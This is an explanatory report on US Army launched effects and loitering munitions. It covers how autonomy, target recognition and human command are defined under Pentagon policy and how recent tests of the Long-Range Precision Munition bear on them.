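# Autonomy and Human Command of Launched Expendable Unmanned Systems

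## What launched expendable systems are and how a mission runs

Launched expendable systems are small uncrewed aircraft and munitions that soldiers launch from something larger, such as a helicopter, truck, ship or bigger drone, and that are cheap enough to lose. Some scout, while others relay radio traffic, jam enemy radios and radars, act as decoys, or destroy themselves by carrying a warhead into a target. The United States Army calls its own family of these systems "launched effects" and delivered them to nearly all of its divisions during 2026.

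The crew that releases one of these aircraft may be tens or hundreds of kilometers behind it, and an enemy will try to jam the radio link between them. Developers therefore install software that can fly the route, search an area and in some cases pick out a target with little or no human help. Whether people remain in command of the result depends on what the aircraft carries and on decisions that different people make, some years before launch and some in the last seconds of flight. Using a camera requires less authorization than using a warhead, although the camera's report can lead to a strike.

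### Four categories that overlap

In a solicitation to industry, PEO Aviation, the Army's aviation procurement office, described launched effects as attritable unmanned systems that a host platform, or carrier, releases from the air or the ground for reconnaissance, electronic warfare, communications relay or strike. "Attritable" means reusable but cheap enough to lose, while "expendable" means not expected to return. Army writers do not strictly separate the two terms. Marino (2026), in *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach*, explains "attritable" as low-cost, reusable and semi-expendable.

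A launched effect is named for how it enters the air, while three related terms are based on what a system does. A loitering munition is a weapon that can wait over an area before it dives on a target and destroys itself. A one-way attack drone flies to its target, often over a long distance, and destroys itself there. A decoy is any flying or wheeled system meant to draw the enemy's attention to the wrong thing or make the enemy reveal a position. Several of these terms can apply to the same aircraft.

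The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, which American engineers copied from Iran's Shahed-136, has been given three different labels. The Vanguard USA's *Army models LUCAS one-way attack drones against A2/AD* calls it a one-way attack drone in the headline and a long-range loitering munition a few lines later. On the October 2026 Army panel that the article covers, Brig. Gen. Steven Carpenter referred to launch effects such as LUCAS, while Maj. Gen. Bernard Harrington listed long-range one-way attack drones and long-range launch effects as separate items. Alderman (2026), in *Drone warfare and Launched Effects*, applies the Army's term even more broadly, to the roughly 200,000 small drones that Ukraine builds each month, whether or not a carrier releases them.

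The Army lists one-way attack drones and loitering munitions separately in a notice seeking vendors who can build 400 units by March 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Launches Manufacturing Rodeo With sUAS Focus, Wants Rapid Builds By March 2027*. The distinction matters for human command. An operator has more time to reconsider when a munition circles for an hour than when a drone flies straight to a preselected place. However, the circling munition also has more opportunity to find the wrong target, because other objects keep coming into its sensor's view.

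### Carriers, payloads and deception

The Army has given helicopters most of its public attention as carriers. On 26 February 2026, an AH-64E Apache attack helicopter launched an Altius 700, a drone from the American company Anduril, less than six months after the Army set the requirement (Daniels, 2026, *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort*). In June, Black Hawk crews at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia launched several medium-range systems and controlled them in flight during a three-day test (Capability Program Executive Aviation, 2026, *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk*).

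Among other carriers, Alderman lists tanks and combat vehicles on land, and landing ships and small boats at sea. The Navy plans to put its maritime version on the Combatant Craft Medium, a special operations boat. The Air Force is starting with the uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft that will fly beside its fighters, and is considering C-130 cargo planes that would release hundreds of drones. The warship USS Santa Barbara launched a LUCAS one-way attack drone from its flight deck in December 2025.

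The payload matters at least as much as the carrier. Alderman lists cameras, heat sensors, chemical and radiation detectors, microphones, jammers, signals-intercept equipment, radio relays and a few small radars, along with a separate series of drones for warheads. In 2023 the Army chose Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to develop jamming and sensing payloads, according to Military Embedded Systems' *UAS spy and jamming payloads garner U.S. Army contracts* (2023). Lt. Col. Hunter Gray, who manages the launched effects program, now says that the payload can change almost in real time to suit a particular unit, according to UA.News' *US Army delivers Launched Effects to 11 of 12 headquarters divisions*, which relays an article from Breaking Defense. If he is right, the same airframe could serve as a scout and a weapon on the same day. General claims about how autonomous a launched effect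 is, or how closely people control it, therefore mean little unless they specify the payload.

The Army has begun to openly discuss using uncrewed systems for deception. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive Its Enemies*, calls deception an emerging primary task for these systems in the service's new concept of operations. In October 2026, Col. Timothy Price, commander of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany, explained how his brigade-sized formation might use it to break through a defended obstacle. In The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors*, Price proposes flying small, cheap drones toward the enemy so that it turns on its radars or switches its electronic warfare systems from passive to active. The emissions would give a division or a higher headquarters a signature to target. Ground robots with decoy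 emitters would suggest a breach at one place while the regiment prepared the real one somewhere else.

No program or named decoy product exists for these concepts yet, but baiting air defenses is an old tactic that cheap drones have made affordable. Bait drones pose a command problem that is easy to overlook. They carry no weapon and apply no force, but they help produce targets, and the officer who must judge whether a target is genuine may have only an electronic signal to go on.

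### Range classes and the state of the program

According to Marino, the Army approved its first requirements for launched effects in 2020 and started the program in 2021. Trials followed at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2023 and in Georgia in 2024. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers test launched effects prototypes* reports that seventeen soldiers tested prototypes in April 2024 at an Army laboratory whose stated goal for the exercise was "No humans at first contact". Operational units first used the systems in a realistic field setting in August 2025 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state.

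*The US Army's Future Vertical Lift Cross-Functional Team Looks at Launched Effects Capabilities* (Roque, 2024) reported the plan for three categories in the spring of 2024. The categories are now short, medium and long range, but Army articles about the program don't give distances for them. The clearest official figure is a minimum. *US Army seeking launched effects for rapid adoption* (Rosenberg) describes a solicitation for air- and ground-launched systems that can reach at least 40 km and remain on station there. Alderman gives a figure for every class and adds a fourth class, but he presents the figures as his own view. His short-range class ends at 40 km, the minimum in the Army's solicitation, so his figures are a rough guide at best.

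In March 2026, the Army picked AEVEX, Griffon and Dragoon as its first suppliers for the long-range class (Buchanan and Thovson, 2026, *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects*).

| Class | Range in Alderman's unofficial reading | Systems or suppliers the Army has tried or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 km (25 miles) | AEVEX Atlas 600, Anduril Altius 600, Raytheon Coyote Block III |
| Medium | 100 km (62 miles) | Anduril Altius 700 |
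| Long | 400 km (250 miles) | AEVEX, Griffon, Dragoon |
| Ultra-long | 1,600 km (1,000 miles) | No public selection under this name |

Army leaders wanted launched effects in every division and every multi-domain task force by the end of 2026. These task forces combine long-range fires with electronic, cyber and space capabilities. UA.News reports that all the task forces and 11 of 12 divisions had received systems, and that the twelfth division was due to start receiving them the following month. Most of the systems delivered were long-range ones from Griffon Aerospace, which Gray says can supply hundreds a month. The Army has not published the total number delivered, the names of the divisions or a full list of the aircraft.

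A division with launched effects in its inventory may still be learning what to do with them, because the solicitation that Rosenberg describes was for systems ready for "operational evaluation" by soldiers. Its first priorities included "inert lethal payloads", which are stand-ins for live warheads. One-way attack drones are more advanced in their use. According to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026), the Pentagon sent more than 1,300 to Central Command, its headquarters for the Middle East, during 2026. LUCAS saw its first combat earlier that year, against Iran.

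The Army is less certain to keep up the pace. Homeland Security Newswire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* cites the departure of the leaders who had championed drones and the planned closure of a specialized drone unit less than a year old. But guidance the new leadership issued in October 2026 suggests the Army will, at least in long-range attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026), the guidance adds one-way attack drones and modular launched systems to rocket artillery as ways to strike, though it also assumes a base budget that stays flat in real terms.

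### One dispenser and one set of controls

Without a common standard, every new drone would need its own launch tube on the helicopter and its own equipment in the cockpit. The Army's solution has two parts.

Skelley (2026), in *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*, describes the Launched Effects Dispenser for Ground and Rotorcraft (LEDGR), a launcher that government engineers designed for both helicopters and ground vehicles. It works with a Modular Effects Launcher that crews can reconfigure for different mixes of munitions, sensors and other payloads. Engineers fired launched effects from a test stand at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama in 2025, then demonstrated the dispenser on an Apache and began fitting it to the Black Hawk. Because the government holds the data rights, it can share the technology with competing vendors. Skelley gives late 2026 as the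 target for fielding. Ballew (2026), writing three months later in *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*, says fielding could come as early as fiscal year 2027. The two dates are compatible because that fiscal year began on 1 October 2026.

Uncrewed Vehicle Control, or UVC, is the common control architecture. Ballew treats UVC and LEDGR together as a universal interface through which an aircrew can plug in and control many kinds of launched effects. LEDGR, the dispenser, determines what can leave the aircraft, but UVC matters more for command because it determines what the crew can see and order afterward. Little public detail on UVC is available. A standard set of controls should cut training time and reduce slips, since a pilot would learn one way to redirect a drone or call it off. It could also mislead the pilot if two drones that look alike on the screen respond differently to the same order.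 Ballew does not say whether UVC includes a common abort command, or how a crew would tell which functions a given drone is performing by itself. How many drones one person can manage through UVC is a separate question of workload.

### A mission from loading to strike

Before takeoff, planners pick a payload, enter a route or search area, and set what the drone may do without human approval. The carrier then moves to a launch point, which for a helicopter can be behind a hill, out of sight of enemy air defenses. After release, the drone flies ahead and radios back what its sensors detect. A person reads the report and decides whether to strike, look again, or move on. Any weapon sent to strike ends its flight at the target, while a scout drone may or may not return. According to Rosenberg's account of the solicitation, the Army wants systems that can perform a mission with no operator intervention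 and still accept new tasks on command.

The most detailed public example is a demonstration at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, in July 2026, part of a large Army experiment with the other services and allied forces called Project Convergence-Capstone 6. According to Ballew, two launched effects with infrared sensors detected, identified, located and reported a threat. A third system, the lethal Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM), then carried out the strike. Ballew adds that medium-range reconnaissance systems at the experiment sent target coordinates in real time to the corps, the headquarters above a division, through the Army's new digital command network. He does not make clear whether these were the same two infrared drones. In a separate demonstration, a crewed aircraft fired an LRPM that, according to Ballew, identified its target independently.

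Two human decisions are visible in this account, but Ballew does not identify who made either. He refers to rapid decision-making about "follow-on kinetic operations", so somebody decided whether and how to strike after the coordinates arrived. He also writes that the lethal system got the call to finish the mission once there was an identified target, so somebody gave that order. The decision to launch is implied, and a photograph shows a Black Hawk firing from the new dispenser on 20 July.

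Ballew's account is more instructive for what it omits. He credits the infrared systems with identifying the threat, but "identify" could mean that software labeled a heat signature, or that a soldier studied the image and agreed with the label. He does not say who had the authority to strike, such as a corps commander or the helicopter crew, or whether that person saw an image or only coordinates. He also does not give any limits on where or how long the munition could fly, the last moment at which someone could have called it off, or the time between detection and impact. He reports no failed attempts. He says launched effects can network as a "wolfpack" to overwhelm air defenses, but gives no specific instance from the exercise.

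Readers cannot tell from the Army's promotional article whether a person checked the target before the munition flew at it. This does not mean that nobody made these decisions, since armies do not usually publish their procedures for approving a strike in promotional articles.

### The Pentagon's definitions and the language of loops

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on such weapons. It replaced a 2012 version and has been under orders for revision since June 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has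 selected.

The distinction depends largely on the word "specific." Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who selects a particular formation is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends a weapon to look for any tank of a certain model is using an autonomous one. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still search for potential targets, track and identify them, cue them to the operator, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and steer the last part of the flight, so long as the operator keeps control over the selection.

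The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Scouts like the ones at Fort Irwin would fall outside it however little supervision they had, unless they counted as part of a larger weapon system. The directive covers non-kinetic as well as kinetic force, but whether it applies to a jammer depends on whether the jammer qualifies as a weapon system, a term the Pentagon defines in a separate dictionary.

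Officers, journalists and campaigners more often describe a weapon by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after somebody approves that particular engagement. With a person on the loop, it attacks unless somebody watching stops it. With a person out of the loop, nobody approves the engagement or is in a position to stop it. These phrases do not appear in the directive and do not fit its categories neatly, because the directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, while the phrases describe what a person can do around the moment of attack.

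Everyday language and the Pentagon's directive describe some weapons differently. An operator who picks out a tank and launches a fire-and-forget missile at it can do nothing more after firing. In everyday language the operator is then out of the loop, but the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the tank. The directive classes a weapon with a person on the loop as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, although the everyday phrase suggests something halfway between human and machine control. The weapon keeps that classification even if jamming cuts the link and nobody can supervise it, because the definition concerns what its makers designed it to allow.

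American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". The rules for the operator's interface are more concrete. Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable, and it must show the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. UVC would have to meet those rules whenever it controls an armed system that falls under the directive.

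### Three ways of fixing a target

Readers cannot tell from either vocabulary what happened in a particular attack. To find out, it is more useful to ask how the weapon got its target, which can happen in three ways.

Planners can set a weapon's coordinates before launch, based on what they believe is there. Nyan, a one-way attack drone from the British company BAE Systems, appears to work this way. The Royal Navy launched four from the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth in October 2026, and by BAE's account, in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, all four hit designated strike points. In that account, BAE does not mention the drones searching for anything. When a person has selected the target at the coordinates, the weapon is semi-autonomous as the directive defines the term. The weakness of this method is that the target may leave, or civilians may arrive, between planning and impact.

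An operator can instead choose the target during flight. The Switchblade 300, a small tube-launched loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, sends video to a soldier, who picks the target and can call off the attack. The directive also classes this as semi-autonomous, even if onboard software handles the final dive. Of the three methods, this one gives a person the most recent view of the target, but it depends on a working link and on the operator checking the video carefully.

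The system can also find a target itself within a class that people have permitted. Israel Aerospace Industries built the Harpy to attack air-defense radars in this way. It circles over an area, detects a radar's emissions and dives on the source. People must exercise their judgment in advance, when they choose the type of target, the area and the time. No person selects the individual radar, so the Harpy fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

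The boundary between these methods can depend on a weapon's use as well as its design. Some homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker switches on. The U.S. Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are inside the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area in which it can find a target. That classification is plausible for a missile that arrives a few seconds after somebody checked the target area, but it is harder to defend for a munition that flies for half an hour toward vehicles, because they can drive away and others can drive in.

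The LRPM at Fort Irwin is hard to classify for a similar reason. The two scouts reported a location, which suggests that the munition received coordinates before launch or a target in flight. Ballew described a separate shot in which the munition identified a threat independently, which suggests that it searched for targets within a permitted class. The munition may be capable of both. Under the directive's approval rules, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as an autonomous weapon system, even if its crews intend to use the autonomous mode only rarely.

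## What the system does without an operator

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by who selects its target, but selecting a target is only one job software can do in flight. Before that, a munition has to follow a route, work out where it is, stay clear of other aircraft and search an area. Afterward it has to steer into the target. One munition may do everything itself except choose the target, while another may need a pilot for everything but the final dive.

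Armies want to automate these jobs partly because they take so many people. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a strike by a single first-person-view drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software can do much of the first two jobs. Whether it should do any of the commander's is a separate question, which is easy to miss when an army or a company calls a whole aircraft "autonomous".

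### Flying, navigating and staying clear

Following a route is the easiest function to automate. A planner enters waypoints, altitudes and times, and the autopilot controls the engine and control surfaces to follow them, correcting for wind. An error puts the aircraft in the wrong place or wastes its fuel. This usually means losing the drone if it is a scout, but an armed aircraft could come down with a live warhead in a place nobody had planned for.

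Newer software also plans the route. A diagram in *OBJECTIVE* (2018), from the Pentagon's media distribution service, DVIDS, shows an early version of Multiple Simultaneous Engagement Technologies (MSET), an Army missile control system. In that version, a computer on a vehicle receives target reports from sensors, calculates grid coordinates, generates flight paths, launches "the appropriate number of missiles" and sends them new waypoints in flight. Most of this is route planning, but choosing the number of missiles is a decision about how much force to use. A commander who thinks of the software as a route planner could delegate that decision without noticing.

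When satellite signals fail, the aircraft falls back on inertial navigation, measuring its own accelerations and turns and adding them up from its last known position. Small measurement errors add up too, and a steady error in measured acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of the time. An error of one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity puts the estimate off by about 18 meters after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten.

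To correct this drift, an aircraft can compare the ground below it with a stored map or image. Army researchers are considering terrain mapping and optical recognition of ground features for gun-fired munitions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army researchers eye AI and machine learning for navigation and guidance* (2026). General Atomics says its LRMP projectile, a different weapon from the Army's similarly named LRPM, already works this way. In Naval News' *General Atomics Pairing GMLRS, PrSM With Multi-Packed LRMP Submunitions*, the company says a downward-facing sensor images the terrain, so the projectile needs neither GPS nor outside communications. The company expected to have the LRMP ready for final testing by the end of 2026.

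People decide which maps to load and how much uncertainty about its position an aircraft may accumulate before it aborts the mission. The uncertainty limit deserves more attention than it usually gets, because every geographic limit on a weapon depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position. If planners confine a munition to a box on the map and its estimate is off by a kilometer, it will search an area offset by a kilometer, while its flight log shows that it stayed inside the box.

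Planners normally prevent collisions by giving aircraft separate altitudes, areas or times. If that separation fails, onboard sensors or shared position reports reveal the nearby aircraft, and the autopilot turns or climbs at once because an operator would react too slowly. A missed warning can lead to a collision that destroys two drones or endangers the helicopter that launched them. A false warning does less damage, but it pushes the aircraft off its route, and a munition may then approach its target from a direction that nobody checked for houses behind the target.

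When several aircraft search together, a person decides how large an area to cover, how many aircraft to commit and what to look for. Software divides the area among the aircraft, reassigns its share if one drops out and passes detections between them. The simplest errors are gaps in coverage and two aircraft searching the same ground.

Sharing targeting data can also spread a mistake. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes an Army idea in which one "leader" munition sends targeting data to the others in a volley so that they can change course and strike different targets. If the leader's software mistakes a row of buses for rocket launchers, the other munitions will fly at the buses. An operator watching the screen could also see several aircraft report the same target and think they had confirmed it independently, when all the reports came from one sensor.

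### From a sensor reading to an alert

Automatic target recognition software searches sensor data for targets. The data may show, for example, the heat in each part of an image, the distance to each point that a laser strikes, or the timing of radio pulses. The software isolates anything that stands out from the background and compares it with stored templates, such as the three-dimensional shape of a tank, or with patterns that a neural network has learned from labeled images. If the match scores above a threshold, the software raises an alert or, on some weapons, starts an attack.

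The score measures how closely an object resembles the examples that developers supplied. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means a 90% chance that the object is a tank only if testers have found, on similar terrain and among similar objects, that nine out of ten objects with that score were tanks. Developers also choose the categories. Software trained to recognize tanks, trucks and rocket launchers may never have processed an image of a combine harvester, but it will still produce a score for one.

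A developer must set the threshold at the factory, or a crew must set it before launch. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more targets. No setting eliminates both errors, because some real targets look less like the stored examples than some harmless objects do. To reduce both at once, the military needs a better sensor, a closer look or better software.

The right alert threshold depends on what follows an alert. A low threshold makes sense for a scout that sends its picture to an analyst, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the analyst's time, but if a munition dives on whatever it flags, a false alarm is an attack on the wrong object. The Army's program manager says that units can change the payloads on launched effects almost in real time. A unit that replaced a camera with a warhead and kept the scout's threshold could therefore attack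 objects flagged by mistake.

### Why accurate software can be wrong half the time

Suppose an aircraft examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. Its software detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 9 targets and about 10 of the 990 harmless objects. Only 9 of its roughly 19 alerts are real, so a munition that dived on its first alert would be slightly more likely to hit something harmless than a target.

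The general formula is simple. With n objects, t targets, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

share of alerts that are real = (d × t) ÷ (d × t + f × (n − t))

The result depends heavily on the number of harmless objects, n − t, which is a property of the place rather than the software. The following invented cases show how much the result can change.

| Case | Targets / all objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
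|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 / 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Stricter threshold | 10 / 1,000 | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Rarer targets | 1 / 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| Camouflaged targets | 10 / 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 20 convincing decoys among the objects | 10 / 1,000 | 90% | 1%, but 90% for decoys | 9 | 28 | 25% |
| Nearly empty test range | 10 / 20 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |

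The first and last rows use the same software. On a desert range with ten targets and ten other objects, almost every alert is real, and the testers may conclude the software is ready. In a town, more than half of its alerts would be false. A detection rate from a range is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know how many harmless objects the testers put out, or how closely they resembled targets.

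Accuracy is even less useful. In the starting case, the software labels about 98.9% of all objects correctly, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, even though software that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

An enemy will try to make both errors more common. The U.S. Army's research laboratory expects jamming, spoofing, camouflage and decoys to reduce the performance of future guided weapons, according to *ARL experts are on target to find solutions for the future battlespace*. Camouflage lowers the scores of real targets, while decoys are worthless objects that score high. The two measures reinforce each other, because if a commander lowers the threshold to find camouflaged vehicles, the software will also flag more decoys and civilian vehicles.

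Requiring two looks to agree before the software flags a target reduces false alerts. If the looks were independent, the software would wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless objects, and 99% of its alerts would be real, but it would also miss two targets in ten. The actual improvement is usually smaller because a second look with the same camera is rarely independent. A bus that resembles a rocket launcher from the air will probably still resemble one ten seconds later. A different kind of sensor or a careful person is a better check, because neither is likely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

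### Choosing a target and steering into it

Recognition labels an object, while choosing a target means deciding to attack that object now. The label can be correct and the choice still wrong, because the tank may be a wreck, its crew may be surrendering, or a family may be sheltering beside it. A person can make the choice by looking at the object, or can approve a prioritized list of target types and let software pick among whatever it finds. With a list, any fact that isn't on it, such as the family's presence, has no effect on the choice unless the software can detect it and has instructions to hold back.

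This choice can also take place outside the munition. *Smart sensor network helps redirect missile* (Sheftick, 2019) describes a test on 28 August 2019 in which a Gray Eagle, a large Army drone, released a small glide munition. A network of sensors then found a higher-priority target, and the munition followed new instructions to change course and destroy it.

The Army plans to do more of this. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a briefing from the office that buys its autonomous systems, includes drones and ground robots that would detect and identify targets and pass "target-quality data" to fire-control networks for immediate attack. It also includes an "automated call-for-fire", a request to the artillery that forward observers have traditionally made. If the Army carries out these plans, a labeling error aboard an unarmed scout could lead to artillery fire, even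 with no autonomous munition involved. CSIS argues for this reason that the Pentagon should count software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, wherever it runs.

Terminal guidance begins after the operator has chosen a target. *Survive and project indirect fires* (Hudson and Haataja, 2018) describes this process on the Single Multi-Mission Attack Missile, an experimental Army loitering munition. The operator watched live video on a tablet and drew a box around a target. Image-processing software locked on to the contents of the box and steered the missile into the target without further help, though the operator could still call off the attack and redirect the missile to another target. In June 2015, the Army fired it at a group of 12 mannequins and a sport utility vehicle, each 25 km from the launch point, and reported direct hits on both.

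At this stage, the tracking software typically errs by shifting from the chosen object to something next to it, perhaps when smoke covers the target or one vehicle passes behind another. The munition then hits something else, even though the operator's choice was sound. The operator can prevent this by waving the munition off if they notice in time and the radio link still works. But militaries value terminal guidance partly because it lets an attack continue after jamming has cut the link, and then nobody can wave the munition off.

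### Harpy, LOCAAS, Harop and Switchblade

The Harpy, which circles an area and dives on radars, can recognize its targets more easily than most weapons that search on their own. Air-defense radars emit powerful, distinctive pulses, and very few civilian objects transmit anything similar, so the false-alarm rate can be low even over a large area. But the sensor measures only the transmission and cannot detect whether the antenna stands in an empty field or on the roof of an apartment building, so people have to settle that question before launch.

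Lockheed Martin developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, for the U.S. Air Force from the late 1990s. It was a 45 kg jet-powered munition designed to hunt for vehicles by itself. It flew to an area using satellite and inertial navigation and scanned the ground with a laser to measure each object's three-dimensional shape. Its software compared the shapes with stored ones, picked the highest-priority match and chose one of several ways to detonate the warhead. People decided where to send it and which shapes to load. The program cost about $150 million before it was canceled.

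False alarms worried LOCAAS's developers from early on. A briefing slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* states that the munition needed advanced algorithms "to limit false alarms encountered during wide area search". The formula above shows why a wide search is the difficult case. LOCAAS could cover about 86 square kilometers in its 30 minutes over the target area. At only 12 vehicle-sized objects per square kilometer, it would examine about 1,000 objects, as many as in the starting case. The flight test that the slide lists for December 1997 used an aircraft with no seeker, so it did not test target recognition.

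Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harop from the Harpy, which left the choice of target to software. A remote operator selects the Harop's target, fixed or moving, using video from its camera. The Harop can stay up for more than six hours and has a communication range of about 200 km. A camera can show many more kinds of target than a radar receiver can detect, including ones that transmit nothing, but someone has to interpret the picture.

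The Switchblade 300, a much smaller weapon than the Harop, also leaves the choice to its operator. A Harop crew may have hours to study a place before attacking, while a soldier with a Switchblade has minutes and a small screen, and is perhaps under fire. Both weapons keep a person in the loop, but the soldier has much less opportunity to notice a mistake.

### What the Long-Range Precision Munition did

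The Army's Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM) combines several of these methods, and the Army plans to start fielding it in 2027. According to *RESPONSIBLE SPEED* (Lawson, Losole and Smith, 2025), its main parts are Anduril's Altius 700M aircraft, an Army warhead, a seeker developed by an Army research center with Hood Technology, and two sets of Army software. One is MSET, the control system whose early version calculated routes and numbers of missiles. The other finds and tracks targets in images. According to *Army program aims to defeat multiple battlefield threats simultaneously* (Skelley, 2026), the combination lets one soldier plan a mission, carry it out and monitor several missiles on a commercial-style Android interface that many soldiers already use.

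In November 2017, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the Army demonstrated a version of MSET meant to let one operator control six loitering missiles against four stationary and two moving targets. According to Hudson and Haataja, the operator would control all six in flight but carry out the final attacks one at a time. The operator therefore limited how quickly the missiles could attack. The developers' next step was software that could complete the final attack while the operator watched and could abort, and they hoped to go from six simultaneous engagements to as many as 20. They called this a move from "man-in-the-loop" to "man-on-the-loop". In their description, the operator would still have positively identified the target.

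This older usage may explain why Ames (2026), in *The U.S. Army's PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy and One-to-Many Control with LRPM*, calls the munition "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)". Ames probably uses "human-on-the-loop" as the MSET developers did, to mean that an operator identifies the target and the munition completes the attack. In its everyday sense, the term describes a weapon that the Pentagon's directive would class as autonomous, which would contradict "semi-autonomous". The word "optionally" also leaves open whether the munition can attack with nobody watching.

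Ballew goes further in his account of the separate LRPM shot at Project Convergence in July 2026, writing that the munition "independently identified and terminated a high-priority threat". He doesn't say what the threat was, what instructions the munition carried or who had approved the attack.

His words could describe two different events. Planners may have given the munition an image of one particular vehicle, which its seeker then found without help. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), a budget document, describes earlier work on an infrared seeker that would attack "user-defined targets from reconnaissance imagery" with no further guidance from the user, though LRPM may not use that seeker. Alternatively, planners may have permitted attacks on a class of vehicles and left the software to pick one, and only in that case would software have selected the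 target.

The Aviationist's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (2026) reports that Anduril's video of the exercise shows an Altius-700 hitting what appears to be an armored ground vehicle. The outlet infers that this was the armed 700M, because the Army had said beforehand that it would fire one as the LRPM. It also writes that a Black Hawk crew used the aircraft "to autonomously find the target", but video of an impact cannot show whether software or a person found the target.

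There is better evidence about who took part. Two months earlier, Lt. Col. Jim Lawson, the munition's product manager, said in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026) that, apart from the pilot, only contractors and program staff would carry out the live firing because of the risks of new technology. If the Army kept to that plan, no ordinary unit decided to attack anything. Test officials control what stands in the impact area of a live-fire range, so they had very probably approved the target before the helicopter took off.

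On this reading, the July shot showed that the seeker could find an approved object on a range. That is a real achievement, but telling an enemy vehicle from a civilian one on a busy road is much harder. Ballew could have prevented the confusion by adding one sentence on what the munition was set to look for.

Distance also matters because information about a target gets older during the flight. Ames gives the munition a range of more than 290 km, while The Aviationist gives 160 km for the armed Altius. DroneXL (2026) puts the armed version's endurance at about 75 minutes. Whichever range is correct, someone who approves a distant target before launch may be relying on information that is an hour old at impact, unless an operator or the seeker checks the target again on arrival.

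### Tests of recognition and teamwork

The Army's most informative recent test of LRPM took place at Tan-Tan, Morocco, during the African Lion exercise. The Army fired two munitions for a simultaneous strike on 2 May 2026 and three more on 4 May. Roaten reports that program staff launched the munitions, then handed control to soldiers for the terminal phase. In one training exercise, a munition flew a 250 km loitering pattern. Ames quotes a user who praised its "accurate and reliable performance" but doesn't give the number of hits, the miss distances or a list of targets.

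Other tests leave similar gaps. A soldier from the Utah National Guard trained on MSET in April 2026 and then ran several missions during an LRPM test at Redstone Arsenal, with what Skelley calls "a successful target impact". Trimble's *Anduril, Army Test Strike and Recon Versions Of Altius-700* reports that an armed Altius-700M struck a tracked armored vehicle in a company-led test at Dugway. These results are good evidence that the aircraft can reach and hit a target, but they do not include a false-alarm rate. To calculate one, testers would have to count the harmless objects that the software examined and left alone.

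The number of test launches is also small. The five shots in Morocco were LRPM's fifth through ninth. Even if all nine had hit, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true hit rate was above about 72%. To show with the same confidence that the software's false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need to present about 300 harmless objects, in independent trials, without a single mistake. Developers can do much of this testing with recorded images, without firing a munition each time, but the images have to resemble the places where soldiers will use the weapon.

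The Army says that launched effects can form a "wolfpack", a group that shares information and coordinates its attacks. Ames applies the term to the munitions in Morocco, which he says demonstrated a self-sufficient "hunter-killer" concept. He reports simultaneous strikes, which munitions can achieve without communicating if software gives each one a suitable route and speed before launch. Munitions can also adjust to one another in flight, which is harder, or divide up a search and agree on which of them attacks what, which is harder still. Ames does not say whether the munitions in Morocco exchanged any data or had to search for their targets.

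DroneXL reports that the armed Altius has demonstrated coordinated strikes, target recognition and collaborative teaming, but it doesn't describe the test conditions or any failures, so the report doesn't show how well the system performs these functions. Shield AI has been more specific about its progress. In October 2026, it and the Australian firm Innovaero said they had put its Hivemind software into the OWL-B, a medium-range loitering munition. Defense Daily reports that the OWL-B was flying coordinated strike missions in simulation, ahead of flight tests.

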